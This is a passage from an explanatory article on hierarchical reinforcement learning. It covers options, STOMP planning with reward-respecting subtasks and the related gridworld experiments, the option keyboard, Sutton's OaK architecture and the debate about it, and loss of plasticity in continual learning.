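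Averages also restrict which values the planner can update. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that in a world with chance events, the planner has to update the values of states, not of individual actions. Suppose an option brings the robot to a table where a cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Reaching to the correct side is worth 1 and reaching to the wrong side is worth −1. The robot can see the cup when it arrives, so being at the table is worth 1. But in the average state, with half a cup on each side, reaching to either side appears to be worth 0, so a planner that uses action values would value being at the table at 0. A state value with a weight of 1 on each cup position gives the correct value of 1. In the paper's test on a corridor with random outcomes, an agent that planned with averages and action values failed to reach optimal behaviour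 in 20,000 episodes, whereas one that learned action values directly from experience succeeded.

### One planning update

With a table of states, the planner can use the 1998 value-iteration rule, which gives each state the largest total that any option offers. With features, it nudges its weights towards that total:

w ← w + α [ max over o of ( r(x,o) + w·n(x,o) ) − w·x ] x

The quantity in square brackets is an error like δ, except that the model supplies the outcome. The planner can apply the update to any state it can represent, whether or not the robot is in that state.

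In the two-room grid, the hallway is 12 steps from the start by a route with no reward or penalty. Suppose the planner already values the hallway at 0.9 and every other cell in the first room at 0. It considers the starting cell:

- hallway option: 0 + 0.99¹² × 0.9 ≈ 0.80
- single move to a neighbouring cell: 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0

The option has the larger total. With a step size of 1, which Sutton and colleagues used for planning, this one update raises the value of the starting cell from 0 to about 0.80.

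Planning with single moves would eventually produce the same number, but the planner would have to update the twelve cells along the route in order, working back from the one beside the hallway. Sutton and colleagues picked cells at random. In a grid of 72 cells, it takes 864 picks on average to update twelve particular cells in the right order, and 72 to update the starting cell once. Better search control, meaning a better way of choosing which states to update, would narrow the gap, but they describe how to do this well as an open problem.

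### When is an option useful to the planner?

An option helps the planner only if its total is the largest in some state. The hallway option has the largest total at the starting cell. An option that reached the same hallway by a shortcut through the penalty region, losing 2.9 in reward on the way, would have a total of about −2. The single move would have a larger total, so the planner would not choose the shortcut.

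Whether an option passes can change as planning goes on. Once the planner has worked out correct values for the cells along the route, the first step towards the hallway is worth 0.99 × 0.806, or 0.80, the same as the option. If all the values and models are correct, an option can at best tie with the best single action, because single actions can achieve the best possible result. An option makes a difference while the values are still wrong, for instance after the rewards have moved. This is why Sutton and colleagues assume a stable model and an unsettled value function.

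Taking the largest total also favours overestimates. If two options are equally good but the model of one is too optimistic, the planner will choose that option and carry the error into its values. Sutton and colleagues suspect this bias is why some of their value estimates in a larger gridworld were slightly above the highest value the agent could achieve.

### Acting on the plan

When the robot has to act, it can choose the option with the largest total from its current state. It could then follow that option until the option ends, which saves computation because the robot deliberates only once. *Discovering Temporal Structure* calls this approach "call-and-return" and points out that the robot can't switch before the option ends, even if a better choice becomes available.

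The agent can instead keep checking, and switch whenever continuing the current option is worth less than choosing again. In 1998 Sutton and colleagues proved that, for fixed options and accurate values, switching like this never makes the agent worse off. They tested it on an agent crossing an open space with seven landmarks, using options that each led to one landmark. The agent took 600 steps when it followed every option to its end. Switching early let it take a shorter path and arrive in 474 steps, with no further planning. The best route using single actions took 425. In 2022, Sutton and colleagues measured the quality of plans by having the agent choose afresh on every step. Options still matter to such an agent, even if it never follows one for long, because they helped it find good values quickly.

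When an agent can switch options freely, options learned directly from the main-task reward may shrink until each lasts a single step and is just an action. A STOMP option has some protection against this because it learns when to stop from its own subtask's stopping value. The robot can abandon the door option halfway without the option learning to end there.

### Could the agent plan its models too?

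So far the agent has used planning only to improve its values for the main task. Sutton and colleagues suggest that it could in principle also use planning to improve its subtask values and option models, since these are general value functions too. It could work out the model of a long option from the models of single actions, without waiting to experience the whole option. They think this kind of planning, which draws conclusions about how the world works from lower-level knowledge, "seems deserving of the name reasoning", but they leave it to future work and did not test it.

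Part of the idea had already worked in a simpler setting. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, built option models out of other option models. To join two of them, the planner adds the first option's reward to the discounted reward of the second, then multiplies the two state parts:

- reward: R₁ + P₁R₂
- stopping state: P₁P₂

Suppose one option takes the robot to the hallway in 12 steps with no reward. A second takes it from there to the kitchen in 20 steps and has a reward part of −0.5. The combined model has a reward of 0.99¹² × (−0.5), or about −0.44, and a discount of 0.99³², or about 0.72. The robot can use this model to make a prediction for the whole trip before taking it. After each addition, Silver and Ciosek's planner also compares stopping with continuing, so it builds the option's stopping rule along with its model. It can then use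 the finished model to build others.

Silver and Ciosek tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 12 discs, ordinary value iteration took 4,096 sweeps. Building option models first and then planning with them took 1,142. Building the models from one another during planning took 13. These counts overstate the reduction in computation, because each update in the last method revises a whole row of predictions. When moves sometimes went wrong, that method needed more updates per state than value iteration on the six-disc puzzle (4,460 against 2,281) and fewer on the eight-disc one (6,858 against 10,059). Silver and Ciosek supplied the subgoals and an exact model of every single move, neither of which an OaK agent would have.

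Models are harder to join when they predict average states. An average state causes no problem at the end of a plan, where a linear value function turns it into a number. In the middle, the planner has to feed the average state, such as one with the door half open, into the next model and decide whether an option would stop there. If the next model is nonlinear, its prediction can be wrong, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* warns that such errors grow with each model added to the chain. Keeping all the models linear would remove that source of error but introduce the inaccuracy that Wan and colleagues found.

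Another solution is to sample possible states instead of predicting their average. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, trained a neural network to generate samples of the states that a policy would reach after jumps of various lengths. It learns off-policy, and part of its training builds long predictions out of shorter ones, which resembles planning a model. The planner tries out sequences of policies by sampling a state from the first jump and starting the next jump there, so it never has to plan from an average of different states. On long simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this improved performance by an average of 200% relative to planning one action at a time. The policies were trained beforehand and stayed fixed, and each ran for a random length of time, with no learned rule for stopping. The result is good evidence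 that an agent can learn long jumps and combine them into plans, but it doesn't show whether STOMP's averages, which take less computation, would be accurate enough to do the same.

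## Does respecting the reward make planning faster?

In the two small gridworlds that Sutton and colleagues tested, their planner reached good values sooner with options that took the reward into account than with options that ignored it. Later experiments on related ideas have had mixed results.

### Two rooms and a costly field

The first gridworld had 72 cells in two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent started in one room, and reaching the goal in the other gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode. Each step in a field between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1. All other moves gave a reward of 0. The best route went around the field and took 18 steps, so with a discount rate of 0.99 the starting cell had a value of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

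Sutton and colleagues compared two options for reaching the hallway. The reward-respecting option, with a bonus weight of 1, learned to go round the field. The shortest-path option, which treated every step as equally costly, went straight through it. The agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn models of the options and of the four single moves. The planner then started with every value at zero and updated cells picked at random. It planned with the single moves alone and with each option added separately.

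Planning found the optimal policy in all three cases. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single moves alone, but slower with the shortest-path option.

The results are measured in look-aheads, each of which evaluates one move or option in one cell. Updating a cell takes four look-aheads with single moves alone and five when an option is added, so 10,000 look-aheads allow 2,500 updates without an option and 2,000 with one. Sutton and colleagues suggest this extra look-ahead and the option's poor route as possible reasons for the slow result. The planner keeps the largest total, so an option with an accurate model can't make an update worse. But an option that loses reward in the field seldom gives the largest total, and it has to do so often enough to make up for the extra look-ahead.

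After about 20,000 steps of wandering, the models were good enough for near-optimal planning. More experience made them more accurate but didn't improve the plans much.

### Does the size of the bonus matter?

Sutton and colleagues repeated the experiment with four bonus weights.

| Bonus weight | What the option learned | Speed of planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoid the field, and in the second room head more for the goal than for the hallway | Fastest at first, then slower |
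| 1 | Avoid the field on the way to the hallway | Much faster than with single moves alone |
| 10 | Something between the routes for 1 and 100 | Still fast |
| 100 | Take the shortest path, through the field | As slow as with the shortest-path option |

They think planning began quickly at a weight of 0.1 because the option was already close to the best policy for the whole task. The result at 10 suggests the weight doesn't have to be exact.

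Still, 1 was a well-informed choice. The hallway is six steps from the goal, so its true value is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Each cell in this grid has its own feature, so the weight on the hallway's feature equals the hallway's value. An agent that had already solved the task would have recorded a highest weight of about 0.95, close to the researchers' 1, but one just starting out would not have.

### Four rooms with unreliable moves

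The second gridworld had four rooms, four hallways and another costly region. A move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in each of the other three directions one time in nine. Sutton and colleagues planned with the single moves alone and then added, in turn:

- reward-respecting options for the four hallways, each with a bonus weight of 1
- shortest-path options for the same hallways
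- eigenoptions based on the first four eigenvectors
- options that the option-critic had learned from the main task.

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions, and then the option-critic's options. This was a harder test than the two-room grid of whether options justify their extra computation, because adding four options doubles the number of look-aheads per update from four to eight.

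Planning with single moves alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, but overtook it and finished slightly ahead of every other method, including the reward-respecting options. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this final lead means much. They measured progress by the planner's own estimate of the starting cell's value, which tends to be too high because the planner takes the largest of several noisy predictions. But this bias doesn't clearly explain why single moves finished first, since with them the planner chose among four predictions rather than eight, which usually inflates the estimate less.

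The researchers also measured the reward that an agent following the plan actually collected. After each planning update, the agent made one trip from the start, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. The methods were harder to tell apart because these results were noisier, but they did expose a weakness in the main measure. In the first few hundred updates in the two-room grid, the planner's estimate for the starting cell was already slightly positive while the agent was still losing reward. The four-room experiment therefore provides evidence about how quickly planning improves, but little evidence about which method ends up with the best plan.

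The option-critic came last even though its agent behaved almost optimally when it followed its own options, and its models of those options were accurate. In one typical run, one option took the agent to a hallway and another took it on to the goal. But the planner also updated cells that the options rarely visited, where their values were poor, so Sutton and colleagues think better search control could help.

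### What did the gridworlds leave untested?

The researchers chose the hallways themselves, so the agent never had to choose which features to build subtasks around. Because each cell had its own feature, nothing the agent learned in one cell carried over to another. The agent also finished each STOMP step before starting the next. Sutton and colleagues say feature attainment is perhaps "the most unproved" of the four ideas in their paper.

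The comparison also depends on where the penalties are. If the two-room grid had no penalty field, discounting alone would favor reaching the hallway quickly, so from the first room the reward-respecting option would take the same kind of route as the shortest-path option. The experiments show that reward-respecting options have an advantage when the direct route incurs penalties, but not how often that happens in a larger world.

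The look-ahead count leaves out the work of learning the options. That may be reasonable if the agent learns an option once and uses it in many later plans, but the rewards in these experiments never changed. Suppose the household robot has learned to go round a rug that its owners want kept clean, and they then move the rug onto its detour. The reward-respecting option now crosses the rug until the robot learns a new route. A shortest-path option would keep the same route, and the robot would only need to correct the reward part of the option's model. Reward-respecting options therefore require extra learning when rewards change often, and the 2022 experiments didn't measure that extra work.

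### Planning only between subgoals

Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, took a different approach to the cost of planning. They point out that a planner that simply adds options to its list of actions still has to update every state, and has to learn models of the options as well as the actions. Their planner updates only a small set of subgoals, such as the four hallways and the goal. For each pair of nearby subgoals it needs two numbers: the discounted reward *r* that the agent collects on the way, and the discounted probability Γ of arriving. It then applies a familiar rule:

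v(g) ← max over g′ of [ r(g,g′) + Γ(g,g′) v(g′) ]

where g is one subgoal and g′ is the next. With only a handful of subgoals, the planner can work through all of them many times between actions.

These values guide an ordinary learner that has no model of its own. For any state *s*, the agent finds the best total it could get by going through a nearby subgoal. Call this Φ(s). After each move from *s* to *s′* it adds a correction to the reward:

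γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a doorway is worth 0.9 and the robot is ten steps away, with no reward on the route. Φ is then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.814. A step towards the doorway adds a correction of zero, and a step away subtracts about 0.016, so the robot learns at once that it has gone the wrong way. Corrections of this form don't change which policy is best, so the robot can still bypass the subgoals if there is a better route.

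The method sped up learning in a four-room grid and in two tasks with continuous positions. In PinBall, where the agent steers a ball past obstacles, the learner with subgoal planning nearly reached its best performance within about 100 episodes. Without planning, it eventually did equally well but took much longer. Lo and colleagues also tried corrections based on straight-line distance to the goal, which helped less, and random corrections, which did harm. The benefit therefore came from what the planner had computed about the task.

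The gains depended on good subgoals and reasonably good models. When a subgoal lay only on the longer of two routes, the agent settled for the longer route. Models with errors as high as 20% in some places still helped, but models trained for only two passes through the data left the agent with a poor policy. Two more passes produced a policy that reached the goal ten times faster. With a neural network as the learner, the method failed at first because some corrections were about ten times larger than the reward. It worked once the researchers limited the corrections to between −1 and 1, or divided them by ten.

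One of their experiments did change the rewards. An agent that already knew the shortest route found a pool of lava on it, where each step gave a reward of −20 instead of the usual −1. The agent updated the reward parts of its models as it went. It switched routes fastest when there was a subgoal on the alternative route, and most slowly when there were no subgoals near the goal. This is encouraging for STOMP, because the planner could redirect the agent by choosing different subgoals. But the researchers picked the subgoals, and in most of the experiments they trained the models beforehand. The options also maximised reward along the way, and the researchers didn't compare them with options that ignored that reward.

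### Has the advantage held up since?

More recent experiments provide evidence about discovered options and about planning with them, but none compares reward-respecting and reward-ignoring subtasks under the same planner.

*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) comes closest to the 2022 comparison. It tested eigenoptions against bottleneck options in grids of four and nine rooms, using agents that learned from experience without a model. Eigenoptions did better in almost every layout, the reverse of the 2022 planning result. Part of the reason is that these agents could use the options to explore. When the agents had to explore with single moves, eigenoptions still led at first but left the agent on slower routes for longer. The grids also had no costly regions for an option to avoid. The two studies suggest that the best kind of option depends on whether the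 agent uses it to explore or to plan.

The same study tested an agent that discovered options while using them, as a complete STOMP agent would have to, adding a new eigenoption every 1,000 steps. It usually learned faster than an agent that used such options only for exploration, but in a few runs in the nine-room grid it did much worse. In one of those runs, it got close to the goal early on, but another option took over before it had tried enough single moves to reach it. When Kotamreddy and Machado used neural networks and images to estimate the options' values, the benefit shrank to a small gain in nine rooms and disappeared in four rooms.

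Options have since helped in much larger worlds, though without planning. Lintunen and Machado found that their Atari agent, Wayfarer, did better overall when it learned how much reward to expect from each option than when it used options only to explore. It roughly matched DreamerV3, an agent that has no options but learns from experience simulated by a model. Wayfarer's median score was about twice DreamerV3's in Montezuma's Revenge, while DreamerV3's was more than six times Wayfarer's in Beam Rider. The two scored about the same in Private Eye. The comparison isn't exact, because DreamerV3 collected its experience from several copies of each game at once. Lintunen and Machado name planning with discovered options as a next step.

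Bagaria and colleagues raise a problem for feature attainment itself. STOMP, which they describe as learning one option per feature, assumes that somebody has already separated the world into features. Their agent, which makes subgoals from a few features of an image, must first find candidate features in the pixels. Their exploration tests support subgoals that involve only a few features, but don't show whether models of the resulting options would help a planner.

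Other researchers have planned with learned options. *OptionZero* (2025) builds them into Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by exploring branching sequences of future actions. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) presents AgentOWL, which learns options and an abstract model together. In tests on simplified Atari games and a simulated block-stacking robot, the researchers gave it an ordered list of goals and counted an option as mastered once it succeeded more than half the time. By planning with options it had already learned, AgentOWL reached a goal that required a long, complicated sequence of single actions. Researchers chose these goals, as they had chosen the hallways in 2022.

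*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) reports a stronger result on established tests of navigation and object manipulation. The agent learned skills from recorded behaviour, along with a model of where each skill leads and how much reward it collects. It then planned directly with the skills, without a value function. It had the second-best average rank in a comparison with six methods that don't use models, and it beat a recent model-based planner in every environment. These results matter because, as Huang and colleagues note, methods that rely heavily on planning have "largely failed to scale" to complex worlds.

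In their navigation tests, they also found that the planner had to keep less information as the skills grew longer. A driver planning a single turn needs to know which lane the car is in, but one whose skill covers the whole trip needs to know only roughly where in the city the car is. If longer STOMP options also let the planner ignore more detail, their models may not have to predict every feature, which would ease the problem of model size. Nobody set this agent a subtask, though, so we can't tell from its success which subtasks are best.

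Another line of work drops subtasks and searches directly for options that reduce planning time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes one version of the problem, in which the goal is to find at most a given number of options that let value iteration reach accurate values in the fewest steps. This search is itself difficult. The survey also covers a 2022 method by Yi Wan and Sutton that looks for options with high reward while limiting how many are available in each state. The limit directly reduces the computation needed for look-aheads, since a planner with a thousand options would take too long if it tried all of them every time it updated a state.

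## What does the OaK architecture add to STOMP?

STOMP on its own has no way to remove a subtask. If the household robot built subtasks around ten features in its first week, it would still be practising those ten a year later, however much the house had changed. An OaK agent keeps track of how useful each feature, subtask, option and model has been, deletes the least useful, and replaces them with new ones. This process is called curation, and it is the core of step 11 of the Alberta Plan.

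### One feature, from creation to removal

Suppose the robot has room for 1,000 features and ten subtasks. Two of its features are "the kitchen door is open" and "the dishwasher is open". It multiplies them to make a third, which equals 1 only when both are open, giving the robot a clear path from the hall to the rack. All 1,000 places are taken, so the robot has to discard another feature before it can add this one. Sutton and colleagues describe this as managing a limited resource, because an agent can gather data on only so many features at a time.

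The new feature starts with a weight of zero. Over the next few weeks, the robot learns how much the feature contributes to the value function and the model, and the feature moves up the ranking. An agent can use this ranking to guide its search for new features and to decide which features its model should include. Limiting the model to the top features could save a lot of computation. A linear model of one option needs 100 million weights for 10,000 features, but only a million for the top 1,000. What the agent learns from modelling and planning also changes the ranking. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this cycle can work fully before the agent has options.

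Once the feature ranks among the top ten, it gets a subtask. The robot learns an option for opening both doors, mostly while doing other things, and then learns a model of that option. Say the option takes 100 steps from the hall, loses no reward and ends in a state worth 0.8. The planner's total is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.8, or about 0.29. If the planner had previously valued the hall at 0.1, the option has improved the estimate, which counts in favour of the option, its model, its subtask and the feature.

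Then the family takes the kitchen door off its hinges. The doorway is always open, so the new feature always has the same value as "the dishwasher is open", which already has a subtask. The newer option no longer adds anything to planning. Sutton and colleagues write that if a model is never useful in planning, the agent should eventually replace it, along with its option and subtask, with new ones for a feature that hasn't yet had a subtask.

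The feature could outlast its subtask if it still helped with predictions. But it duplicates another feature, so the robot has little reason to keep it. Deleting a feature has wider effects than deleting a subtask, because other features may be built from it.

### How should the agent measure usefulness?

In step 2 of the plan, Sutton and colleagues ask how an agent could score a feature by all its effects, including its likely future usefulness. They leave this as an open research question. An obvious measure, how often the planner picks an option, could go wrong in at least two ways.

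An option can stop looking useful because it has already served its purpose, as the hallway option did once the planner's values were correct. If the robot judged options by the past month's planning, it might delete its door-opening option in a month without parties and have to relearn it after the next one. To avoid this, it would need a longer memory or an estimate of how likely the house is to change back.

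A simple count would also favour options whose models are too optimistic, making them look more useful than they are. Further learning should correct the models once the robot acts on its plans, but by then a flawed option might have replaced a sound one.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the biggest ambition of his company, Oak Lab, is to build a mind that keeps its knowledge coherent while continuing to change. He contrasted this with large language models, whose developers check what the model has learned and then freeze it. Curation could help by removing the agent's unneeded models, but the ordinary learning rules would still have to keep the remaining ones accurate.

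### The option keyboard

Step 11 also gives the agent a way to combine options. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into a working method from an analogy of Sutton's, in which the agent acts by playing a piano with one key for each action. A conventional agent plays one key at a time, and every note has the same length. Options allow longer notes, and combining options allows chords. A robot that can walk and can grasp a cup could then do both at once without learning a new skill from scratch.

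In the Alberta Plan, each subtask has one key, and the agent specifies what to play with a list of numbers, one per key. If each key is either on or off, ten subtasks give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. Leaving out the list with every key off, there are 1,023 chords, including the ten with only one key on. Twenty subtasks would give more than a million. The numbers can also take values between 0 and 1, so the agent could emphasize one feature more than another.

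The plan describes two designs. In the first, the agent learns one option per feature and blends the selected options in fixed proportions. In the second, it treats the combination as a new subtask, with the usual reward and a stopping value proportional to the chosen features, and learns an option for that subtask.

An example shows why the difference matters. The robot has time for one trip with a tray, and it takes everything it finds at the place it visits. One key stands for cups on the tray and another for plates.

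| Destination | Cups | Plates | Cups plus plates | Cups minus plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shelf | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Sideboard | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The cup option goes to the table and the plate option goes to the shelf. If the robot follows each option half the time, it brings back three items whichever one it follows. If it instead tries to collect the most cups and plates combined, it goes to the sideboard, where neither option would have gone, and brings back four.

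Barreto and colleagues make the same argument about policies in general. Suppose an agent knows two ways of grasping an object. Both work, but a mixture of the two movements may miss the object, because blending them loses their shared purpose. They therefore combine the goals instead. They also found a way to avoid learning a new option for each chord, which would otherwise be the main drawback of the second design.

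Their method first evaluates every known option against every goal. Let Qᵢⱼ(s,a) be the total the agent would collect towards goal i if it took action a in state s and then followed option j. For a chord with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the agent picks the action with the largest value of

max over j of [ w₁Q₁ⱼ(s,a) + w₂Q₂ⱼ(s,a) + … ]

If the estimates are accurate, the resulting behaviour does at least as well on the combined goal as any of the original options, and often better, though it isn't guaranteed to be the best possible. Ten options and ten goals require 100 of these value functions, which cover all 1,023 chords and every intermediate strength. Weights can also be negative, as in the last column of the table, so the agent can pursue one goal while avoiding another. Barreto and colleagues showed benefits in a resource-management problem and in navigation with a simulated four-legged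 robot.

Each reward-respecting subtask already includes the main-task reward, so adding two together this way would count the reward twice and halve the bonuses relative to it. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep the reward as a separate goal with a fixed weight of 1. In the plan's second design, the stopping value covers only the chosen features, whereas the 2022 formula also includes the estimated value of everything else about the final state. For a robot combining "door" and "cup", a nearly flat battery would therefore not lower the value of stopping.

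Chords also make planning harder. In both designs, the model learns about the chords the agent actually plays and treats each list of numbers as an arbitrary name, so the planner can't infer what "door" and "cup" do together from what each does separately. Trying all 1,023 chords at every update would take about a hundred times as many look-aheads as trying ten options, and Sutton and colleagues don't say how the planner should narrow the choice. Curation adds to the difficulty because replacing a subtask changes the meaning of its key, which is part of half of all chords.

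### The 2025 version

In his talk at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Sutton set three goals for OaK. The agent should be domain-general, with nothing in it specific to any world. It should be experiential, gaining knowledge as it operates without depending on a special training phase. And it should be open-ended, with only computing power limiting how sophisticated its ideas can become. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* gives a different third principle, the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single numerical reward. Sutton also relied on this hypothesis in the talk.

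Sutton built up to OaK from simpler agents. The first learns a policy and a value function from a complete description of the world's state. The second constructs its own description from what it observes. The third also learns a model and plans with it. OaK adds subproblems, each aimed at attaining one feature. The "knowledge" in the name Options and Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options until they stop.

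The complete agent runs eight processes in parallel. Most of them have a clear counterpart in the Alberta Plan.

| Process | What the household robot might do | Closest steps in the 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a policy and value function for the main task | Get better at loading cups | 4 |
| Generate new features from existing ones | Combine "kitchen door open" with "dishwasher open" | 2 |
| Rank the features | Find that the combination helps predict reward | 2 and 8 |
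| Create a subproblem for each highly ranked feature | Set itself the problem of getting both open | 10 |
| Learn solutions to the subproblems | Practise opening both | 10 |
| Learn models of the options and actions | Predict how long that takes and what else changes | 8 and 10 |
| Plan with the models | Decide whether to open both before collecting cups | 7 to 10 |
| Keep records of how useful everything is, and curate | Drop the subproblem when the kitchen door is gone | 11 |

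The five FC-STOMP steps, from feature construction to planning, run through these processes as a cycle. The Decoder describes the cycle as self-reinforcing, because features that help with planning and problem-solving become the basis for more abstract ones. For example, a robot that has learned to open doors and pick up cups might combine features from both skills into "cup in hand at an open dishwasher". Attaining that feature is a harder subproblem, but the robot already has options for the parts. Once it can do this reliably, it might then use the feature to construct "living room clear of cups". Each round lets the agent plan in larger steps.

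This depends on the agent making good combinations. A thousand features can form 499,500 pairs, and most pairs, such as "curtains closed and battery above half", would be useless to the robot. The agent can use the ranking to reject a bad feature only after spending time and memory testing it. So how quickly the agent's ideas improve depends heavily on the feature generator, and Sutton has not settled on a single method for generating features.

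### What changed from 2022?

Feature construction, the "FC" in the new name FC-STOMP, was already part of the 2022 plan, in which the agent made features and discarded the less promising ones. Sutton has moved that work from an early research step to the front of the cycle. The abstract published by Amii also gives more prominence to learning a separate step size for each weight, which was step 1 of the plan. The abstract adds that the agent should set these step sizes by "online cross-validation", a way of tuning its own learning as data arrives.

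The eight-part outline and the published abstracts no longer include the option keyboard. Without it, an agent can still aim for a combination if it first constructs a feature for that combination, as the robot did with the two doors. This is slower than playing a chord because the agent has to learn a new option for each combination. But the agent only has to consider combinations that made it into the ranking, instead of searching through 1,023 chords.

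OaK also gives less attention to other agents. The 2022 plan singled out environments that contain other intelligent agents and ended with a system that amplifies a partner's intelligence. Neither is among OaK's eight processes. Robin Chauhan, host of the reinforcement-learning podcast TalkRL, said just after the talk that this surprised him, since human intelligence may have evolved from social needs. An OaK agent could still learn about people as part of its environment, but the outline doesn't treat them differently from objects.

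The stated ambition has also grown. The 2022 plan described Oak as the third in a series of prototypes, while the 2025 abstract presents it as a vision of how superintelligence could arise from an agent's experience.

### How much did Sutton consider finished?

In the talk, Sutton marked his own progress on the eight parts, using four descriptions:

- apparently finished
- held up only by the lack of continual deep learning and meta-learning
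- rich in ideas, but still without a definite proposal
- probably easy, but impossible to finish before the other parts exist.

The second description includes continual deep learning and meta-learning, which are a serious obstacle. Continual deep learning means training a neural network indefinitely without it forgetting what it knew or losing the ability to learn. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, for instance by adjusting step sizes. The policies, options and models of a large OaK agent would all depend on networks that can learn this way. The Decoder reports that Sutton considers OaK out of reach until such learning is reliable.

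The 2022 formula is a specific proposal for posing subproblems, so that part is fairly mature on paper. Curation fits the last description best, because the agent has nothing to keep records on until the other parts work. It may be harder than that description suggests, because usefulness is hard to measure.

Sutton was still cautious in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" of how all the steps could be done. He also said that the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. This is an overstatement, because the DreamerV3 agent improves its behaviour using a model it has learned. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself. That is closer to what the field lacks, although some recent agents have planned with skills they learned.

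### Does OaK ignore the bitter lesson?

Jake Beck, who had just heard Sutton's lecture, raised one of the first objections. He told the TalkRL podcast that he found it odd for Sutton to warn against building in structure and then present an architecture with so much of it. The architecture includes features, subtasks, options, models and planning because a person decided that an intelligent agent needs them. Beck argued that an agent could learn these abilities, including how to learn, if it had a memory and trained on enough data from enough tasks. He pointed to large language models, which can pick up a new task from examples in their context.

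Alex Goldie agreed. He said most breakthroughs in the past decade of deep learning came from removing structure and using more data. He didn't dispute that an intelligent agent may need to plan or use skills at several levels. But he argued that a sufficiently expressive system will develop these abilities if they are necessary, and that handcrafted rules could limit its progress. He took the talk as a useful list of capabilities a system should have, which designers could check for without building each one in by hand.

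The best reply is that the bitter lesson is about what the designer builds in. An OaK designer specifies how to make and test abstractions, and leaves the agent to find out whether its world contains doors or cups. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the lesson permits "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. OaK could use more computation to test more features, practise more subtasks and plan further. Sutton also said that nobody can specify the right abstractions in advance, because they depend on the agent's world. Cornelius Braun, another researcher on the podcast, recalled him saying that people may build in assumptions but shouldn't be proud of it.

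That answers the charge that OaK contains knowledge about particular worlds. It doesn't fully answer Goldie, because a theory of how minds should work is also a human idea, and it could be wrong in ways that more computation won't fix. For example, OaK creates one subtask for each highly ranked feature. If useful skills often don't correspond to single features, a larger OaK agent will use its extra computation on the wrong subtasks unless it happens to construct better features. Sutton and colleagues could defend the choice with their 2022 result that options learned directly from the main-task reward were often indistinct or useless. But that result came from one older method in a small grid, which is very different from the large memory-based systems Beck had in mind.

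Beck's second objection was that more meta-learning would mean more training in advance, which Sutton wants to avoid. Researchers usually get a system to learn a learning algorithm by training it on many tasks before putting it to work. Javed's account of Oak Lab's work suggests an answer. He told Sequoia Capital that earlier meta-learning research assumed a known collection of problems, whereas he and Sutton want the agent to learn how to learn from a single stream of experience. The household robot would adjust its step sizes while clearing cups, without first training in a separate set of practice houses.

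This removes the contradiction, but it leaves the agent with much less to learn from. A system trained in advance can see thousands of houses before it is placed with a family, while the robot sees only one. Sutton likes to cite squirrels as animals that learn without the internet, but Goldie said that a baby squirrel doesn't start from a random network, because evolution has already given it behaviours to build on. Sutton accepts this kind of prior knowledge in principle, and expects people to copy experienced robots and let the copies keep learning. The first OaK agent would have no predecessor to copy, so its built-in structure would have to provide some of what evolution gave the squirrel.

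## How much of OaK has been built?

Researchers have built and tested several parts of OaK, but nobody has shown the whole cycle running at scale. OaK needs neural networks that keep learning reliably, and the field doesn't have them yet. In his MIT lecture in May 2026, Sutton called this "the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples", according to The Tech, and said that researchers had needed such networks for 40 years. A second obstacle is getting an agent to generate new features from the ones it already has.

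Neither problem arose in the 2022 gridworlds, because each cell had its own fixed feature. The household robot would need a neural network, in which each weight affects many predictions.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network is made of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and gradient descent then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers normally do this in a training phase, with varied examples mixed together, and then stop. An OaK agent has to keep doing it for as long as it runs, using its experience in the order it arrives.

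One of the two ways this can fail is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge. The robot might spend a month learning to load a new dishwasher and then be unable to dock with its charger, because the two skills share weights. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example damages its existing knowledge. Companies can avoid this by combining examples from many users into one update, but a robot in one house has only its own stream of experience.

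In loss of plasticity, the network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. The robot might still dock well but never master the new dishwasher. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured how severe this can be. Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 classes to make a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so a drop in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

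On early tasks, conventional networks classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers for learning features, and some did worse. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

A test with a simulated ant-like robot is closer to what OaK would have to do. The robot controlled eight joints and earned reward for moving forwards efficiently. It learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Its environment had not changed, but an agent's data changes whenever its behaviour does, so the same problem could arise in a household where nothing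 was moved. Dohare and colleagues found that most of the network's units had become dormant.

### Continual backpropagation

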